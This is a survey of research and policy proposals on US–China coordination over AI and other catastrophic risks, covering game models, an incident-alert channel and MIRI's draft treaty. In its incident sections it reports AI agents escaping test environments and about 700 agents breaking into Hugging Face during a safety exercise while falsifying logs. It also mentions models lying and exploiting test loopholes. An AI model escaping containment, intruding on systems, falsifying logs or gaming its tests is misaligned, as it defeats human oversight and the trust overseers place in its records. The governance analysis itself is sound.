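# Research on US–China coordination on AI and other global catastrophic risks

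## Why researchers single out the United States and China

Researchers who work on US–China coordination study how the two rival states could lower the risk of a global catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war or pandemics without first settling their rivalry. The field is small and dates from about 2018. Coordination here means that rivals adjust their conduct to each other's, by agreement or tacit restraint, whether or not they share aims.

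A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large share of humanity or do comparable harm worldwide. No government can remove such a danger by acting only within its own borders. A state with strict laboratory rules can still suffer an epidemic that began in a careless laboratory abroad, and a state that holds back a dangerous AI system does not stop another from building one. Economists call such harms negative externalities, because they fall on people who had no part in causing them. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, applied the term to four extreme risks from AI: dictatorship made very hard to overthrow by surveillance and autonomous weapons, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a gradual loss of values as competitors sacrifice what they care about to keep up. Dafoe thought that badly aligned systems would be much more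 dangerous if countries race, since racing developers are reluctant to spend time and money on safety work.

Effective Thesis' *Great Power Coordination*, a December 2022 guide for students choosing a research topic, names China, the United States, India and Russia as the powers whose cooperation is needed on global catastrophic risks. It puts the US–China relationship first because of the two countries' combined economic, technological and military weight. It also cites power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely as a rising state's power approaches that of the established one. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reached the same ranking by elimination. Its *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* ranks Russia lower because it has a weaker technology industry and a smaller economy, and India lower because it seems less likely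 to lead in new technologies. Britain counts as a contender in AI only because the laboratory DeepMind is based in London.

Researchers first made this case based more on China's expected progress than on its capabilities at the time. Brian Tse, a policy affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told an audience in about 2019 that China was nowhere near the United States in overall AI capability, but that judgement is now dated. 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, updated to January 2026, says China has its own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and that its government spending on AI research is of the same order of magnitude as America's. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can offer capital and energy but do not yet compete near that level. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General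 Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors expected the race between the two leaders to intensify as the technology approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level ability across most tasks.

The case for studying only the United States and China is weaker for risks other than AI. China has nuclear weapons, is North Korea's largest trading partner and is home to nearly a fifth of the world's population, so nuclear safety and pandemic control both need its participation. But an account of nuclear risk that leaves out Russia's arsenal is incomplete, and an outbreak can begin in any country.

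Four terms recur in this subject. Official talks, or Track 1, are meetings between government representatives acting in their official capacity. Unofficial dialogues are meetings of experts without official authority. They are called Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials join in a private capacity. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that makes each side less likely to misread the other but does not limit anyone's capabilities. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

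### How the research agenda formed

Dafoe's agenda, drafted in 2017 and issued in August 2018, gave the field most of its vocabulary. He defined a technology race by the large gains it offers for being ahead of others. Such gains give each competitor a reason to sacrifice safety or transparency for a better chance of leading. He also asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, a question that still divides the field. He found this plausible but wanted to know how robust it was, and he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. The answer matters for policy because, Dafoe reasoned, if close races are the dangerous ones, AI leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. That conclusion is in tension with scientific openness between the United States and China.

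Dafoe then conjectured six conditions that make cooperation on AI more likely:

1. Both parties see a strong interest in agreeing.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They share an idea of what compliance would consist of.
4. Each can check compliance easily, publicly and fast.
5. A party that the other cheats loses little, for instance because a cheater would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage.
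6. The temptation to cheat is otherwise low.

He thought AI met the last four conditions poorly. He saw some hope for the first if both sides came to believe that unrestricted racing threatened human existence. He thought the second counted in AI's favour because China and the West had "a relatively cooperative relationship" compared with the parties to earlier arms races. Few would describe the relationship that way now, and Perry World House and RAND forecast the opposite. Without the second condition, coordination depends more on shared fear and on technical means of verification.

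The same year, in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, and Tse (2018) argued that few people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, knew much about China. They proposed "China specialist" as a priority career. The revised article sets a modest target of about ten people with at least three years' study of the relevant topics or residence in China, roughly four of them working on AI. As an example of what goes wrong without such people, it cites one possible Chinese rendering of "existential risk" that is so close to the title of a computer game that it loses credibility.

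Tse's later talk divided AI risk into accidents, misuse and the race to develop the technology, and looked for existing cooperation on each. On accidents, he cited the Chinese company Baidu, which had joined the Partnership on AI, an international consortium, out of concern for safety, and a nuclear security centre in Beijing that both governments fund. He proposed joint safety workshops, common benchmarks and technical standards. On misuse, his model was FIRST, which shares information on computer security incidents. It grew out of a 1989 attack by an early computer worm and listed ten American and eight Chinese members when he spoke. He suggested that laboratories in both countries agree on norms for which research to publish.

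Tse had more difficulty with the race. He illustrated it with Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash. By his account, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared its sensitivity would make them look bad beside competitors. He noted that norms between states, such as China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, can add stability. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and he left open how anyone would define a pledge not to use certain kinds of it, let alone verify that a state had kept it. His most ambitious proposal was for leading laboratories to copy a clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI and start helping it. Such a promise is voluntary, and laboratories are least likely to keep it when they have the most to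 gain from competing. Tse also set aside industrial espionage, the fusion of civil and military research in China, and civil liberties, all of which critics of cooperation regard as central.

Military cooperation entered the agenda with *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Imbrie and Kania evaluated AI safety and security measures that could be both feasible and useful to each side. A related CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, explains that military cooperation on safety lowers the risk of accidents and miscalculation but may also make a rival's systems more reliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, later examined confidence-building measures and set out the benefits and possible drawbacks of each (CNAS, 2021).

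By December 2022, when Effective Thesis compiled its guide, the agenda had widened to include outer space and pandemics, but its core had changed little. Seven of the guide's nineteen questions come from Dafoe or from Todd and Tse.

### What the questions ask for

One group of questions concerns Chinese views of AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline* proposes a survey of Chinese computer scientists on AI progress and the importance of safety, modelled on a 2016 survey of AI experts, and asks how the Chinese government shapes its technology policy. The survey requires expertise in survey methods and access to respondents, while the policy question requires people who can read party and ministry documents in Chinese and interview the people who write them. The survey alone would not answer the policy question, which is the more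 important of the two, because the scientists do not decide what the state does.

Studying ways out of a race requires both formal models and the history of earlier races. Dafoe ordered the possible ways out by how explicit they are. A norm can arise without a formal agreement but tends to be crude. A treaty specifies what counts as compliance but takes more cooperation to reach. An institution adds staff who can settle ambiguous cases. Dafoe thinks cooperation often starts with norms and becomes more explicit later, which historians can test.

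Third-party verification is partly an engineering problem and partly one of institutional design. Dafoe sketched four models for an international agency, from weakest to strongest. It could only set safety standards, which he thought almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible. It could also inspect, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does in trade disputes. It could have the power to enforce its rulings itself. Or it could take over the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic materials in 1946. Engineers have to find out what an inspector could detect without exposing secrets, and political scientists have to explain why a great power would submit to inspection. Archival work on the failed atomic plan bears directly on the second question.

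Effective Thesis takes up a question from the charity adviser Founders Pledge about how well particular programmes work, including Track 2 diplomacy and academic, business or scientific exchanges. Governments tend to permit such meetings when relations are already improving, so simply comparing what they did after meetings with what they did without them would make the meetings look more effective than they are. Careful case studies that trace one idea from a meeting into a policy are slower but more convincing.

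The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, observed that little research compares different countries' rules for preventing laboratory accidents, and even less measures which rules work. Filling this gap requires comparative lawyers to read the statutes in each language and find out whether laboratories follow them. A single researcher could make real progress on this without access to secrets or senior officials.

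### Two games behind the debate

Much of the disagreement about coordination is about what kind of strategic situation the two countries are in. Tse remarked after his talk that parties are more likely to cooperate when they have large gains to share and common losses to fear, but he did not go through the game theory. In a simple model, each country chooses between restraint and racing. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

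| One country's choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Trust does not help, because a country certain that its rival would hold back would still do best by racing.

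The assurance game differs only in that a country that races against a restrained rival gets 3, perhaps because a rushed system endangers its own builder. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both hold back.

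Evidence of danger can change the payoffs. If it convinces a government that winning the race is worth 3 rather than 5, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If it also lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. However, the evidence has to convince both governments, and each has to know that the other is convinced. A government that sees an assurance game but believes its rival still sees a prisoner's dilemma will expect the rival to race, and will race too.

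Verification by inspectors who report that the rival is keeping its word can raise a government's estimate of *p* from 60 per cent to 90, which is enough to make restraint the better choice in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification makes no difference unless detected cheating brings a penalty. Suppose a cheater is caught with probability *d* and then loses *F*. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − *dF*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *dF* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations. This is why Dafoe is interested in agencies that can authorise sanctions.

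Real governments have more than two options, and companies make many of the choices that the model assigns to states. In many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, rivals keep cooperating because each can punish cheating later, but that threat won't deter a side that expects a single breakthrough to settle the contest. The model still helps identify the main disputes: how dangerous each side believes AI to be, how much one side gains by racing while the other holds back, and how well anyone could check for cheating.

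The US and Chinese governments agreed on an official AI dialogue in September 2026. There are four competing views of what such coordination should aim for: limited cooperation while the rivalry continues, binding limits on the most dangerous AI, securing an American lead first, and coordination as Chinese officials and experts conceive it.

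## The case for limited cooperation while the rivalry continues

The narrowest of the four views is that the United States and China should cooperate only on dangers that would hurt them both, and compete as before on everything else. These dangers are accidents, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, and misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen.

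Much safety work benefits a country even if its rival does none, whereas in both games set out above, a country that holds back loses out if its rival races. If testing a model before release lowers a country's payoff by 1 but spares it an expected loss of 3 from misuse, the country gains 2 whether or not its rival tests. Each country also gains when the other tests well, because a pathogen designed with a Chinese model could kill Americans, and vice versa. Advice on testing is therefore worth giving to a rival, as long as it does not also help the rival build stronger systems. Inspectors matter less than they would under a treaty, since a government has little reason to cheat on a measure it would take anyway.

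*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) explains that under this approach neither side adopts a test or a restraint in exchange for a concession. The paper's model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the paper, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had already decided to follow it for its own reasons.

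Another argument for cooperation is that any attempt to keep powerful AI out of China will probably fail. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think that American export controls, the legal limits on selling chips and chipmaking tools abroad, have slowed China but can only delay its development of very powerful systems. China has the engineers, and each tenfold increase in computing power brings a much smaller gain in performance, so a lead in chips matters less than it seems. If they are right, American safety will depend partly on how carefully Chinese developers handle dangerous systems. Brundage and Werner add that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while competing for nuclear advantage and reactor sales.

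A narrow agenda also needs fewer political allies. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter export controls, as accepting that even an escalation of controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. McGuire wants the talks to leave export controls out. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, agrees and rejects any trade of "chips for safety". He bases this on the failure of the first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who wanted the controls lifted.

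### What the proposals ask for

Three American researchers visited Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026 to argue for work on loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. They were Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Kelly presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, of watching for agreed warning signs before a crisis develops. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report that they found a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries in their conversations with researchers, officials and companies. This is their own judgement after six days, and people who attend forums on AI cooperation are more likely than most to favour cooperation.

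Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, worry more about individuals who could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid from anywhere in the world. They want the two countries to develop a shared understanding of the risks and exchange best practices for reducing them. In a separate article, Singer proposes starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or sharing specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

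The philosopher Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong makes more ambitious proposals in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong 2026). He proposes a joint Track 1.5 committee to maintain indicators of dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans in AI systems, where scientists could also compare warning signs they have seen in unpublished models. He also wants the two governments to track and neutralise dangerous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) released by malicious third parties, and he calls for more open academic exchange. The committee is the easiest of these to start. Tracking third parties would draw on intelligence that neither government likes to reveal, even to allies.

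Brundage and Werner want the United States to reassure China that it does not intend to use AI to threaten Communist Party rule, and to offer cooperation on guardrails against catastrophic harm from either country's systems. They also expect that the two countries will need commitments each can verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. This goes beyond parallel action, towards the binding limits that other researchers favour.

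Supporters of narrow talks disagree about how much to attempt at first. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks the governments could create a crisis mechanism and define red lines, meaning conduct that both rule out, for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too much for the next phase and would have technical officials only compare methods until some trust returns. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution takes a middle position, calling for official channels, nonbinding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about misuse and accidents (cited in MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*).

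Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper sees the two countries' interests converging on oversight of the most capable ones. A terrorist can remove the safeguards from such a model without its developer's knowledge, so these models fit the definition of a shared danger. But Chinese companies release almost all their models with open weights to win users at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore support joint work on securing open models and warn that China would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to weaken its industry.

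Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how difficult it can be to separate safety from competition. The model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic shared it with selected organisations to help them strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander note that no Chinese institution was among them and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Unrepaired Chinese software endangers both countries, because criminals who attack it could halt Chinese manufacturing and disrupt supplies everywhere. But attackers could also use such a model to find vulnerabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to such models off the agenda, which would make the talks easier to hold but exclude one of the most useful things the United States could offer.

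### What American and Chinese documents have in common

A narrow agenda needs concerns that both countries already share. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such concerns in 44 policy and corporate governance documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024 and analysed them in the original languages. They used an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, to compare the risks identified and the governance methods favoured in the documents.

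Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap between US and Chinese documents in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many groups in governance and for using AI itself to improve safety. They recommend building diplomatic dialogue on such common ground.

Chinese and American rules on AI can differ greatly even when they share a heading. China's 2023 regulation of generative AI requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", while Biden's executive order of the same year required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Because of this difference, officials from the two countries would find it harder to discuss what content is safe than to discuss how often a model recommends the wrong dose to a hospital.

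The American part of the comparison is out of date. It relies heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and all the documents predate the AI agents that caused the incidents of 2026. The overlap on transparency and reliability gives officials something to discuss. But these are also concerns about ordinary products, so the overlap is weak evidence that the governments agree about engineered pathogens or loss of control.

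### How an incident channel would work

The most concrete proposal is a channel for each government to tell the other about a serious AI accident or attack. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to create one (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal left out chip controls. The White House describes the channel as being for "super intelligence" incidents, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

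Triolo, Chan and Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told the American broadcaster VOA what such a channel would need. Their suggestions can be combined into five steps.

1. **Companies report to their own government.** Triolo says that both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a duty, a government may learn of an accident from the news, or from the country that suffered it.
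2. **Officials decide whether to notify the other side.** The governments have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for example when an AI system knocks out a hospital's computers by accident.
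3. **A staffed office sends and receives the notices.** Triolo would give this work to technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.
4. **The office protects sensitive details.** Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on this.
5. **The gravest cases go to the leaders.** Sisson says that an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both presidents.

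Triolo's trigger and Chan's would produce very different channels. Unauthorised access is easy to define and may come to light before any damage, but it could generate so many notices that officials stop reading them. Serious harm would produce few notices, and some would arrive after the other government had begun to respond. The governments could send routine notices of unauthorised access between technical offices and reserve urgent calls for serious harm. Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst, has proposed graded response levels.

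Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could notify the other of an accident to make clear that nobody meant it harm, or of a criminal attack to get help in stopping it. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described a third use for such notices, warning the other side when an autonomous system has done something that could be mistaken for an attack.

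Protecting details also affects whether a government sends a notice at all. Let *c* be the harm to the sender from embarrassment and disclosed information, *L* the loss from a mistaken retaliation, and *q* the amount by which the notice lowers the chance of one. The notice is worth sending when *qL* > *c*. If a mistaken retaliation would cause a loss of 100 and the notice lowers its probability by two percentage points, the notice is worth 2, so a government will send it if *c* is 1 but not if *c* is 3. Rules that limit what the sender must disclose lower *c*. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* identifies the two main leaks to avoid: knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and unintended disclosure of what a country's systems can do.

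Parts of this design were still missing in late 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

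### A worked case: an American agent on a Chinese server

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers. The test is meant to run in a closed environment, but the agent gets out and enters a server at a Chinese university.

The company notices that the agent has left its authorised environment, shuts the agent down and reports to a US government office. The office confirms that the server is in China. That is enough to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but Chan's also requires the intrusion to have done serious damage. If the office sends a notice, it gives the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, and whether the company has stopped the agent. The notice also states that no government agency ordered the operation.

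The Chinese office passes the addresses to the university, which isolates the server. The office also tells the military and security services that the Americans have reported an accident. If the server also connects to a power grid, both offices alert their leaders. The hardest decision for the Americans is whether to describe the flaw that let the agent in. The university needs the description to repair its system, but attackers could use it to break into systems that haven't been repaired yet. A reasonable compromise is to send the repair instructions first and explain the flaw later.

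All of this assumes that the company knows what its agent has done. An intrusion in July 2026 shows how long finding out can take. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation that month. The table applies the dates from these two reports to a hypothetical case with a Chinese victim.

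| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | That an intrusion had occurred, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it and moved to contain them | That an American company's agents were probably responsible |
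| 26 August | METR published its findings | How the agents had coordinated, and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them |

A duty to report within an hour would not have helped before 20 July, because OpenAI had nothing to report until then. For about nine days after the attack began, a Chinese victim would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders and falsified logs, which look much more like a state operation than a failed test. An explanation of the agents' apparent motive would have done the most to calm suspicion, but it came more than five weeks after OpenAI identified the agents.

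The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as notices. If the Chinese office could ask whether an intrusion came from an American system, the US office could question the few companies with agents capable of it. That might have prompted OpenAI to search its records sooner. Even a reply of "we don't know yet, but we are checking" would at least have shown that the US government was not trying to hide an operation. Companies would also have to keep records that their agents cannot alter. The cross-border case is no longer hypothetical, since Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

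### Whether anyone would answer

Critics of hotlines can point to a poor record between the American and Chinese militaries. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, just after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a secure call between the defence secretary and his Chinese counterpart.

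These failures came from a lack of will, since the equipment worked. Better equipment would not help when a government refuses a call because it wants to show anger, or because nobody on duty has authority to speak before the leadership has settled its position.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, therefore propose supplementing the communication line with regular meetings of a standing body. This body would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. Its subgroups would bring together technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, so that the person who receives an alert already knows the sender and what the terms mean. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also urge the two governments to make a habit of talking before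 they need it.

Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Talks based on this model could be suspended in the same way during a confrontation over Taiwan, when either side would be most likely to mistake a stray AI agent for an attack.

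The Pentagon's calls, which Beijing refused, were meant to start a conversation, whereas an AI notice listing the addresses of a runaway agent is useful even if the recipient never replies. The governments could promise to keep sending such notices even when one of them suspends meetings. This answers the objection fairly well when the country whose agent has escaped knows about it. It helps much less when the victim has to ask, as a Chinese victim would have had to do in July, because the other side may not answer.

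A government may not believe even a prompt answer from the other side. An intelligence agency that had broken into a Chinese network could claim that a company's AI agent had escaped, and Beijing would have no immediate way to tell whether that was true. Reviews after each incident would help, especially if the government that gave the answer released enough of the agent's records for the other side to compare with its own. A government would also be more credible about a large accident if it had reported small ones honestly for several years.

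## The case for binding limits on the most dangerous AI

An incident channel helps only if people can still act on the alert. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability in all fields. Supporters of binding limits think that after an accident, such a system could permanently take power from people, and a government alerted an hour later could do nothing. They conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it.

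The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that turned from technical safety research towards policy in 2023. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article.

### The premises and who denies them

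The argument starts from the claim that methods of controlling advanced AI may fail. Developers train a system rather than writing its goals line by line. Training sets billions of numerical values, and nobody can reliably tell from them how the system will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and that models lie and exploit loopholes in tests. These faults do not prove that a stronger system would seek power, but the argument does not depend on proof. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These answers are rough guesses, but even a much smaller risk would be unacceptable in a nuclear power station.

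Some AI companies expect to solve the control problem by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve it, and that systems strong enough to do so may already be dangerous.

The argument also assumes that a race shortens the time for testing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it does, because faster development leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. If a race doubles the speed of development, a more capable generation arrives after six months instead of twelve. The paper is responding to people who favour racing, who say that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so slower development would slow their work too. Tests also lose much of their value when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. A government could hire more safety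 researchers to make up for the lost time, but that would not speed up legislation or negotiations with a rival.

Finally, one country's restraint achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Those who want to secure an American lead accept this but argue that China need not consent, because a sufficiently powerful United States could impose limits on everyone. Advocates of defensive technology argue that a failure could be repaired. MIRI replies that some weapons, perhaps including engineered pathogens, are much easier to use than to defend against.

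Supporters of limited cooperation can accept all of these premises. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to need verifiable commitments eventually, so they disagree with MIRI largely about when to make them and how far they should go.

### What the draft agreement contains

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Members could keep buying AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

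The draft limits the amount of computation used in training, counted in operations (FLOP), and the size of chip clusters, measured against Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training below these bans | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
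| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Keeping a chip cluster | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban on new training would be strict, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded its limit by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using these models, but developers could not train successors on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, which is closer to the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. But they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

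The limit on clusters makes secret training slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Better algorithms would undo this protection. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after one year the hidden cluster could match the two-year run in eight months. After a little over four years, a run below 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

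The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a small group trying a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The ban could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court has never settled whether the government may treat privately developed ideas as secret from the start.

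An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate monitoring and could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The consensus rule prevents either country from outvoting the other, but it also weakens inspections. A member that suspects a secret project can request a surprise visit within 24 hours, but the council must approve it by consensus. The draft would therefore let either country veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would then depend on its own intelligence agencies and the routine monitoring of declared chips.

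A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, require the government to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

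Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such force, such as the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. China or the United States might well retaliate if its data centre were bombed, whatever it had signed. The more believable penalty is therefore that the other side would resume training, which deters a government only if it prefers the halt to an open race.

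Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign this treaty now. They propose a staged path that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and adds more demanding obligations as political support grows. The incident channel could be an early step. Monitoring could also start with the largest data centres, covering those with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Phasing it in this way would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but a government that meant to cheat could use that time to hide its smaller clusters.

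### How MIRI compares the alternatives

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favour building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development, and then halting that development at some point. In a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, companies continue with little government intervention. Under Threat of Sabotage, states slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

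| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are the authors' judgement, and another researcher could reasonably rate several differently. For example, the low risk of war under a halt depends on states complying, because using force against a violator could start a war.

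The agenda lists about 400 research questions. Those about a halt include which chips governments would need to monitor, what besides chip controls and better security could restrain AI development, and how governments should respond to an emergency. For a national project, Barnett and Scher ask how to measure the American lead and how the project's leaders could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous. Threat of Sabotage raises the question of how security could be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt the work.

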